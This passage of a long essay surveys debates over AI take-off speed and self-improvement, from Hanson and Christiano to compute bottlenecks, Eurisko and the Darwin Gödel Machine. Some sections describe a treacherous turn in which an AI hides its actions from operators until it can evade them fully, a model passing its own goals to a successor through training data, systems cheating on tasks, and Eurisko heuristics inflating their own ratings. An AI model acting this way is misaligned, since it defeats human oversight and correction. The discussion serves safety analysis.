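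Bostrom had also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel saw no reason to expect this and proposed experiments on AIs below human level to find out when it happens. A point Yudkowsky made in 2021, while criticising Christiano, also applies here. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to do nothing until it can hide everything, because its operators might catch it. Until then, observers would see nothing wrong. An experimenter could partly get round this by giving a weak AI a false opportunity to act unseen, but only until the AI can tell false opportunities from real ones. Goertzel's experiments could therefore teach people a good deal about whether AIs deceive, but they are less useful for showing that a much more capable AI won't.

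More generally, he complained that Yudkowsky and Bostrom kept moving from "possible" to "likely" without an argument. That is often fair, though he had no numbers either and called his own view an intuition. He was more worried about malicious people misusing early AGIs, and thought AGI might save humanity from other dangerous technologies. Those are reasons for building AGI, but they don't bear on whether its builders should prepare for a take-off that most of them consider possible.

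### Many contributors

Hanson's answer depends on what the rest of the world does in the meantime, whereas Goertzel's depends on what an early AGI can do. In the 2008 debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collected, Hanson accepted that machines could make growth much faster, but he doubted that one team's system could go from too small to notice to powerful enough to take over the world, mostly by improving itself.

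His reason was that progress consists mostly of many small improvements, made by different people who buy and copy one another's work. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and getting a lot of detail right mattered more. He therefore admired Cyc, a project that had spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand, and he expected powerful AI to need more knowledge than any one team could supply. New technologies also tend to converge on shared standards, and teams that keep to a private standard lose access to everyone else's parts.

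How productive a project must be to keep up while working alone depends on how well improvements transfer between projects. Suppose a hundred equal projects each find one improvement a month. If they trade everything, each gets a hundred improvements a month, so a project that trades nothing would have to be a hundred times as productive. If each improvement instead loses 99% of its value when another project uses it, each trading project gets the equivalent of about two improvements a month, and the lone project needs to be only about twice as productive.

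Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that the loss is large. He thought AIs of different designs would find it much harder to trade knowledge and skills than Hanson supposed. In 2008 nobody could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it into a new chess program or data-mining system. An AI had little reason to trade if producing what it needed took less effort than translating somebody else's work. Hanson answered that this favoured projects that adopted a common standard, since they could share with one another and would beat those that didn't.

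Hanson better predicted how AI developed. Most large language models use variants of one architecture, researchers publish many of their methods, and some companies release trained models for anyone to download and adapt. A company can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model. But the leading laboratories keep their strongest models and much of their training method private, so their improvements reach other projects after a delay.

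This delay matters more when new generations arrive faster. If rivals take six months to copy an improvement and a new generation takes a year, the leader is half a generation ahead. If a new generation takes a month and copying still takes six, the leader is six generations ahead. Trade therefore keeps projects level only if copying speeds up along with the research. Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that a small, unknown team will overtake everyone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large laboratory could pull away from others of its size.

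### A worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was then at OpenAI, published the best-known argument for a gradual take-off in February 2018. He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which will already change the world nearly as much. In particular, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before one that is great at it. He expected AI to push world growth to about 50% a year before it reached 100%, with a gap of years, not months or decades, between the two.

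Investment is one reason to expect a gradual take-off. If investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, somebody would almost certainly have paid half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it. Christiano also answered the usual counterexample, that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a small evolutionary change. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and a quality that is not selected for can change abruptly. AI developers will try to make every version useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

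The record of other technologies gives him some support. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, large sudden jumps are rare in technology generally, so we would need a special reason to expect one near AGI. One reason people propose is the difference between humans and other hominids.

Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that there would always be some earlier version of the AI, but denied that it would come years earlier or have an effect roughly in proportion to its ability. He gave the example of *Homo erectus*, which was slightly worse than a human but built no spaceships at all. For self-improvement, he again used the example of a nuclear reactor, where raising the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 completely changes the outcome.

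Yudkowsky is right about the reactor, but his example depends on many generations. After a thousand, a factor of 0.999 leaves 37% of the original neutrons and a factor of 1.001 gives 2.7 times as many. Neutrons go through a thousand generations very quickly, but a laboratory that needed three months for each new AI would take 250 years. Over the first few generations, nobody could tell the two factors apart. The comparison therefore favours Yudkowsky if an AI can rewrite itself in minutes, and Christiano if every round needs a long training run. Neither can infer the length of the gap just from the fact that mediocre self-improvers come first.

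### The test of doubling world output

Christiano proposed a way to tell who was right. He calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the one year starts, because any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubles, unless output fell earlier. Christiano expected a slow take-off, and also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled over two. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

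Kokotajlo looked for precedents by applying the same four-to-one ratio to much longer periods of economic history. One case nearly qualified, because world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the 1,200 years before that. He didn't count it because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, which made the later rise look more abrupt.

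Critics accepted that the test was clear but doubted that it measured the right thing. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Even if AI improves steadily, it hardly affects the total until its part is nearly as large as the rest. Suppose AI makes up 1% of an economy of size 100 and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. The total goes from 100 to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. It doubles in the fourth year, and no four-year doubling is complete when that year begins, so this take-off counts as fast under Christiano's test. If AI tripled every year instead, its growth would be just as steady, but the take-off would count as slow.

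World output is also an odd measure of technology. If AI made half of all goods ten thousand times cheaper and didn't change the price of the rest, measured output might rise little more than if the first half had become ten times cheaper, because people would still be paying for the other half. Yudkowsky added that law and habit limit how quickly anyone can use an invention. An AI that could build houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them. He expected output to stay on its usual trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules, and he thought that AI would then kill everyone.

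Other critics pointed out that people could lose control of AI before it had much effect on growth, so a "slow" result wouldn't show that people were safe. They also pointed out that the result depends on how soon superintelligence follows the first economically important AI. If the gap is only two or three years, there isn't time for a four-year doubling, however smoothly the technology improved in between, so a "fast" result wouldn't refute Christiano's argument about worse versions. The test is even less useful to a project that wants a warning, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over.

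### Research without a self-rewriting agent

Drexler argued in his 2019 report that self-improving AI, which Christiano still wrote about, was the wrong thing to look for. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing a design, writing the code, training the model, comparing the results and choosing what to try next. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, with a separate system for each, and with enough automation the research loop could become explosively fast.

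A seed AI needs all the same research abilities, combined in one agent that can safely rewrite itself. Drexler concluded that automated research was the more direct path to an intelligence explosion. He claimed only that a developer who wanted faster progress didn't need a self-rewriting agent, not that nobody could build one.

He thought this was good for safety. If one system proposes changes and another tests them, people can inspect what passes between them and decide which steps need their approval. None of the systems needs long-term goals, because each has a limited task. One objection is that research doesn't divide so easily into separate tasks. Somebody has to notice when an odd training result means the whole plan is wrong, and a system that follows the project from beginning to end may do this much better than several specialized ones. If so, competing developers will be tempted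 to build the agent even though they could manage without it.

The large laboratories have taken Drexler's path, but without using the parts he described. They train one general model and run many copies of it as agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same model may propose, write and review a change. If a fault makes the model overlook certain errors, the copy reviewing the work is likely to overlook such errors too.

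A general model that works on its successor also revives the worry about goals. If it had its own goals, it could try to pass them on through the training data it prepares, without changing its own code. Practice at the laboratories therefore supports Drexler's view of where the loop would run, but gives much less support to the separation that made the loop look manageable.

### What a gradual take-off asks of a project

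None of the four men predicted a take-off that would be slow in the ordinary sense. Christiano's "slow" scenario could take the world economy from growing 3% a year to doubling every year within about five years. Hanson wrote in 2008 that if the next great change in growth resembled the last two, the world economy might soon double every few weeks or months. A laboratory that expects either of these has perhaps as long to prepare as it takes to build a few data centres, so smooth growth is not a reason to put off its plans.

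Goertzel's plan needs to state when observation stops and the common decision begins. By his account, that point comes no later than an AGI as good as a smart computer scientist, so a project that follows him should keep testing its systems on AI research and not just on general knowledge. The project also has to work out how a pause would happen. Goertzel thought humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and he publishes his code so that anyone can use it. Once many groups have the code, the people who vote to pause may not be the people running it. He accepted that risk because he trusted a broad community more than a small secret one, but it means the option to pause has to exist before he releases the code.

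If Hanson is right, a single project has little influence over the overall pace, because if it stopped, the others would carry on with almost everything they had before. Its main duties are then to check the models and tools it takes from other projects, to warn them about faults in what it has shared, and to seek agreements that bind them all. The danger is that every project correctly says it isn't in the lead, while the group as a whole goes faster than anyone can handle.

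Christiano's mediocre self-improver is useful to a project only if the project recognises it. Staff would have to measure how much each model speeds up their own research and compare the figure with the previous model's. They would also have to start early on any safeguard that takes long to develop. If a method for checking an AI's goals takes two years to develop, and the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement is also two years, work on the method has to begin as soon as the mediocre version appears.

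A laboratory on Drexler's path has a duty to use different systems for proposing and checking, and to have people approve the most important steps. It could easily give up this separation, and keeping it will slow development proportionally more as research speeds up. A two-week human review lengthens a one-year generation by about 4% and a four-week generation by 50%, so managers will have the strongest reason to drop the review when the AI is improving fastest.

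## The case that self-improvement will not run away

Goertzel, Hanson, Christiano and Drexler disagreed about how a take-off would go, but each thought that machines could eventually make progress much faster. Some AI researchers doubt this. They accept that AI helps to improve AI, but they expect friction to keep progress from running away. If they are right, a project can reasonably give take-off little weight and spend its effort on other risks.

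### Intelligence and its setting

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He thinks intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together. In an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that people who expect an explosion mistakenly treat it as a property of a brain alone, like a building's height. In his view, intelligence shows only when a capable mind meets a suitable problem, so Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he hadn't met the right one at the right time. Much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. So Chollet doesn't expect a better brain to achieve much more unless everything around it improves too.

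Chollet's other argument is that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His main example is science, which produced computers and the internet, which in turn speed up science. The number of scientists and the computing power they use have grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks scientific progress has been linear. He relies on work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. If progress were exponential, significant discoveries would have come faster and faster, but the graph of significance over time was roughly flat.

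Chollet's explanation is that "exponential progress triggers exponential friction". Researchers make the easy discoveries first. After that, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, members of larger groups spend more time keeping one another informed, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment. Whenever people remove one bottleneck, another takes its place. He called this an intuition and said he wasn't trying to prove anything.

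Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). His best objection to the first argument is that it would also rule out humans. Chimpanzees have bodies, environments and problems too, and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable. He also argues that the careers of geniuses don't show much. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so we can't infer from the small differences between humans what very different hardware could do. No human could reinvent the strategy of Go alone and then beat the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did it in three days by playing against itself.

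This answers the claim that an explosion is impossible, but Yudkowsky's reply about friction is weaker. He points out that the world economy also uses its own output to grow, and that it has kept growing exponentially because people find ways round its bottlenecks. But he broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on human bureaucracies, and he doesn't expect a unified agent to have the same trouble. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence is rarely enough to change history, but he thought science had been accelerating because it uses its own results.

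Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of units. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, progress is linear when measured in doublings and exponential when measured in calculations per dollar. Experts who judge each decade's discoveries about equally important may be counting something more like doublings.

The bigger problem for Chollet's comparison is Yudkowsky's earlier point that people could never reinvest their gains in their own brains. A fully automated laboratory could reinvest its gains in its workforce, because software that became twice as efficient would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and calculates that a fully automated workforce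 would grow that much in months or years even at the current pace of efficiency gains. Friction might still outweigh this growth, but the history of science can't show that it would, because the number of scientists has never grown so quickly.

Chollet conceded in the interview that explosive growth is probably possible, to some extent, within one specific field. AI research is such a field, and a take-off inside a laboratory could begin there.

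### Self-improvement with losses

AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a more practical case in 2026 in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that for a loop to run away, models must be able to keep improving themselves, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects models to become central to their own development, but with so many losses along the way that the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

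Lambert says AI agents are good at automating research that aims to lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful to people, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for finding good model designs automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

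Using many agents at once is another difficulty. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, and some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computers, though he considers this a minor source of friction.

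However, losses alone don't stop a loop from accelerating. If each improvement would otherwise be 50% larger than the last, the improvements shrink only when friction removes more than a third of each one. Lambert's conclusion depends on how large the losses are and whether they grow, but he gives no figure for either. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

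An Interconnects reader asked Lambert the most important question, whether the friction is permanent or just today's bottleneck. Lambert's point about hundreds of agents is strong if only the number of agents grows. But each generation should also be better than the last, and better agents can make up for having far fewer of them. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online.

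The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to think that AI could also get past Lambert's first obstacle. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as arguing that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because both offer many easy gains to anyone persistent enough to look for them. He says models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. If he is right, a machine can make up for a lack of intuition by trying far more ideas than a person. But a mathematician can tell when a proof is finished, while a laboratory may need months of use to find out whether a model is better.

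The early evidence doesn't settle whether self-improvement will run away. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the non-profit METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but only on "well-specified tasks", the kind Lambert expects AI to do well.

Even if Lambert is right, a project still needs to plan. He expects momentous and socially destabilising changes within a few years, and thinks that AI may soon pass a loose threshold for AGI. A project that agrees with him can worry less about losing control within a few weeks, but it will still use AI for much of its research and will need a way to supervise that AI.

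Whether the losses are large enough to stop a runaway depends on their source. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how shortages of human labour, compute and data could each reduce what better AI adds to the next round of research. Long training runs and falling returns to research could do the same.

### Compute for testing ideas

AI researchers have to test an idea to know whether it works, and the tests run on expensive hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If the number of computers for experiments stayed the same, most of those researchers' ideas might have to wait to be tested.

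In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used company data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more researchers can keep adding to the research effort even if the hardware never changes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and fixed hardware puts a ceiling on the effort.

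In Whitfill and Wu's model, if compute and research labor are substitutes, an explosion on fixed hardware is possible as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, by so much that a constant number of human researchers could cause one without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

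The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff uses figures on staff, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the elasticity measures how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee.

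The baseline specification, which counts compute in the ordinary way, gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. This means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. By this estimate, compute and labor are strong substitutes, so a shortage of hardware need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second specification counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to staff, even though compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements, so extra researchers would add almost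 nothing unless they also had more experiments to run.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with parts of the data and with another way of calculating the price of compute:

| Data | Elasticity, counting compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
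| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The optimistic result isn't secure, because the 0.89 in the bottom row is on the other side of the threshold. The pessimistic result has a deeper problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data can't show what companies do when that number changes. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

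The threshold of 1 also matters less in practice than in theory. An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on growth, but that ceiling can be very high. Suppose that labour and compute start with equal weight in the formula, the hardware stays fixed, and the elasticity is 0.89. A thousand times as much labour then multiplies the research effort by about 16, and no amount of labour can multiply it by much more than 300. If progress kept pace with effort, a 16-fold increase would fit a decade of research into less than eight months. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the effort. The sceptics' case therefore requires an elasticity well below 1.

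The choice between the two specifications depends on whether informative experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If researchers can always learn what they need from a small run of fixed size, it makes sense to count compute in the ordinary way. If they always need a run a thousandth the size of the largest, they can run a thousand trials with the compute of one full-sized run, but each trial still takes more compute as the largest models grow, so the second specification is right. Better algorithms don't remove this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for research and training in the same proportion.

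Chan and colleagues find evidence both for and against relying on small experiments to predict results at larger sizes. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but they may learn little from small experiments about which methods work at much larger sizes. A laboratory could use its own records to check whether the rankings of methods in small trials held in full-sized runs, and whether the trials had to get bigger over the years to remain reliable.

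The main answer to the argument that limited compute will slow self-improvement is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast as humans but can use only ordinary computers. They would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, and he guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. That guess allows for losing 95% of the extra speed to waiting, and progress would still be much faster than it is now.

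### The tasks that stay with people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI then does 95 days' worth of the work instantly while the other five days' worth continues at its old pace. The project now takes five days, so research is 20 times as fast. Improving the automated part further can't speed up the project, because that part already takes no time. If AI takes over only 80 days' worth, the project still takes 20 days, so research is at most five times as fast.

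This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design and which Lambert uses to illustrate the limits of adding agents. If *s* is the share of the work that keeps its old pace, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*).

As *k* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*s*, but it can be far below that limit. If AI did the 95 days' worth of work ten times as fast, the whole project would take 14.5 days, a speed-up of just under 7.

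Even the cap of 20 assumes that people whose work AI has taken over can help with what remains. Suppose five senior researchers in a laboratory of 100 people decide which experiments are worth running, they are already fully occupied, and nobody else can do their job. If AI made the other 95 people's work instant, each project would finish sooner, but the laboratory couldn't take on more projects than before.

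The example makes friction look permanent because it keeps the unautomated share of the work fixed. Halving that share doubles the cap on the speed-up, which is 20 times when 5% of the work remains, 100 times at 1%, and 1,000 times at 0.1%. Going from 95% to 99% automation therefore raises the cap fivefold, as much as automating the first 80% does. A laboratory that had automated nearly all its work and seen only a moderate gain might conclude that the self-improvement loop was weak shortly before its largest acceleration.

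The cap rises faster if AI learns new tasks than if it only gets more efficient at old ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology lets a given amount of compute do more research and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by μ%. If μ is 1, each doubling of the technology level halves the share, so in the example above the cap would go from 20 to 40 and then to 80. If μ is 0.1, the first doubling would raise it only from 20 to about 21. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and a higher cap wouldn't help a laboratory that was waiting for hardware.

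Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will slow the rest. They cite theoretical work in which self-improvement can still run away if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Some difficult work therefore remains today, but these failures are weak evidence of how much will remain after the next few models.

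Some tasks will stay with people only because the laboratory wants them to. If human approval of important changes takes up 5% of the original working time, the work can speed up by at most 20 times however capable the AI becomes, but managers can remove that limit whenever they like. A project that relies on such bottlenecks to rule out a take-off should therefore be able to name the tasks that will limit the speed-up and explain why it won't automate them. If it is spending heavily to automate those same tasks, its argument depends on that research failing.

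### Data and feedback

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people had written. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also have trouble writing useful examples for a system that is better at the work than they are. A self-improving AI would then need another source of training data.

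Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can produce many maths problems with answers, keep the ones that pass a check, and use them to train its successor. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A program can check each step of a formal proof without human help, and can run code against tests in seconds. The model can therefore make millions of mistakes, get feedback on each one almost immediately, and learn from the attempts that succeed. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours in a similar way, since a program could apply the rules to determine who had won.

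Biology has no such checker. Whether a drug shrinks a tumour depends on a body whose workings nobody has fully described. A computer can simulate the parts that scientists understand, but it can't reveal what the simulation leaves out, which is often what they most need to learn. Researchers therefore have to test the drug in cells, animals or patients. Responses take time and vary, so researchers have to repeat the experiment to separate a real effect from chance. If each experiment takes two weeks and depends on the result of the previous one, a laboratory can complete at most 26 successive experiments a year, no matter how fast its AI thinks.

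People who expect a fast take-off answer that AI won't need much data of this kind. As Transformer summarises their view, AI would first automate its own research, where synthetic data is easiest to make. It would use that research to find a learning method as efficient as a human's, and could then learn other fields from mostly synthetic data and a few real observations. Nobody has found such a method yet. But, as Yudkowsky fairly points out in his reply to Chollet, proving that a system needs some experience doesn't prove that it needs a lot. An AI that needs experience to control an unfamiliar body might need three days of it or three decades.

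AI research is closer to programming than to biology, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result without leaving the computer. But AI research lacks a perfect test, so Lambert's objection that a better score may not mean a more useful model applies here too. A system that learns only from its own tests could become very good at passing them, and Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks. To correct for this, a laboratory would need evidence from real use, which arrives much more slowly than test scores.

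The shortage of biological data is a weak reason for an AGI project to dismiss take-off. It would limit what an advanced AI could do in medicine, but AI research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. A model could get much better at designing its successors while still depending on slow experiments in biology, so its developers would have to deal with faster AI research long before they saw comparable progress in medicine.

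## What happened when systems were built to improve themselves

Programmers have been building software to improve itself since the 1970s, so there is direct evidence on how far self-improvement goes, as well as comparisons with science and economic growth. Every such system could change only part of itself, and the fixed part explains much about where the gains ended.

### Eurisko and rules for finding rules

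Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 after an earlier program of his, AM, had stalled. AM discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to the ones it already had. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) attributed the stall to AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try next. They suited its starting concepts, but AM couldn't find new heuristics for the fields it uncovered.

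Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could work on another. Lenat gives this example:

1. A heuristic called H12 had often been useful. A general rule recommended generalising any operation with a good record, so Eurisko put H12 on its list of tasks.
2. Another rule noticed that H12 applied only when several conditions held together, and loosened it by changing "and" to "or".
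3. The new version passed its quick check for relevance much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before.
4. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to change "and" to "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. Eurisko followed the new rules only some of the time and recorded the results, and this one survived.

This is a small case of improving the improver, because the last step changed how Eurisko would look for heuristics from then on.

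Eurisko's best-known success came in a Traveller wargame in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko varied the design, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for the next designs. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. That fleet won the 1981 US national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different Eurisko fleet won in 1982. According to LessWrong, the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the tournament if he entered again.

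Much of this success came from loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat also went through the results every morning during the 1,300 hours of computing, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

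Eurisko did worst at modifying its own control code, the part that determines what it works on, which is the kind of change that matters most for take-off. Lenat wanted it to make such changes, but they always introduced bugs. Eurisko's heuristics could also inflate their own ratings. A new one, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the discoverers of every valuable conjecture. The heuristics could alter any safeguard in the code, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where they couldn't change it.

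There are several explanations of what held these programs back. Lenat blamed the language in which they stored their ideas. AM wrote a mathematical concept as a few lines of the programming language LISP, and a blind change to such short code often gave another sensible concept. But a heuristic could take more than a page, and a blind change to that much code nearly always breaks it. Lenat divided the heuristics into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and valuable new heuristics began to appear. By Lenat's account, Eurisko had to keep inventing new kinds of parts as its ideas grew more complicated.

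After partly rebuilding both programs at MIT, Haase (1987) concluded instead, in *Discovery Systems*, that a program's discoveries must be in a form that its own methods can work on again. One of AM's methods turned collections of objects into what Lenat recognised as numbers, but the method couldn't find any structure in its own results, so AM used it only once.

Hall blamed the size of the search. As a program builds more complicated structures, it has more possible next changes to sort through. Evolution faces the same problem and still got far beyond single-celled life, so he thought there must be some way to keep the search manageable. LessWrong's history also cites a lack of knowledge. People had to enter many new concepts into Eurisko by hand for every subject, which led Lenat to start Cyc, the store of common-sense knowledge that Hanson admired.

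These explanations are compatible, since in each of them the program runs out of worthwhile changes that it can find. But they suggest different remedies, and Lenat admitted that his own argument was circular because he had drawn his criteria from the cases they were meant to explain. Outsiders could check little of this themselves. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* says that Lenat never released the source code and that his introductory paper leaves a programmer mystified. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding the code in public archives in 2023, and the GitHub user seveno4 has published a version that runs, in *EURISKO*. Somebody could now measure what Eurisko achieves without the help Lenat gave it every morning.

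### The Gödel machine and the demand for proof

Eurisko kept changes that seemed to work, which is how H59 got through. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, requires proof instead. As he describes it in *Gödel Machines*, the process works like this:

1. The designer gives the machine a utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing, such as its total future reward. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code and whatever is known about its surroundings.
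2. A proof searcher, which is part of that code, goes systematically through pairs made up of a proof and a program.
3. The search succeeds when it finds a proof that running the program, and so rewriting the code, will bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching on.
4. The machine runs the program, and the new code takes over.

Further searching might find an even better rewrite, so the proof in step 3 has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. In a later history of AI, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber says the machine can therefore be designed so that every rewrite is globally optimal, even one that destroys the proof searcher. No part of the code has to stay fixed. But the machine judges each change by its current utility function, so it won't adopt a new goal unless that function favours doing so.

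The design's weakness is that useful changes are rarely provable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI programmer. The tool might help one system and confuse another, depending on how the system's language model was trained and what task it has. To prove that the tool helps, one would have to derive from axioms how a model with billions of parameters will behave on new tasks. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* acknowledges that the machine can remove an inefficiency only if the benefit is "provable at all".

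Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. One search method Schmidhuber suggests, devised by Leonid Levin, gives a program *n* bits long about one part in 2ⁿ of the running time. A proof-finding program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, would get about one part in 10³⁰. If it needed a second to find its proof, the whole search would take far longer than the age of the universe. The machine could replace this searcher with a better one, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that replacement.

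There are no measured gains from the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version remained out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived, and the system it then describes drops the requirement to prove that a self-modification will help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent, which means a language model together with the ordinary program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite this surrounding program but not the model. It starts with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and then repeats a cycle:

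1. A fixed routine picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many descendants are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's test records are used to propose one new feature, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent takes a short programming test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and if it does well, it takes longer tests.

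The archive keeps the DGM from getting stuck in dead ends. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only its best agent would have discarded them.

The DGM made 80 new agents in each run. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or about eight hours per agent with two in production at a time. It also incurred "significant API costs" (fees for using the language model).

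The same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote every change in both runs. Zhang and colleagues later ran the finished agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without further self-modification, and its SWE-bench score rose to 59.5%. The original agent scored only 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The DGM's changes to the agent were therefore still useful with a better model, but the DGM had no way of producing a better model itself.

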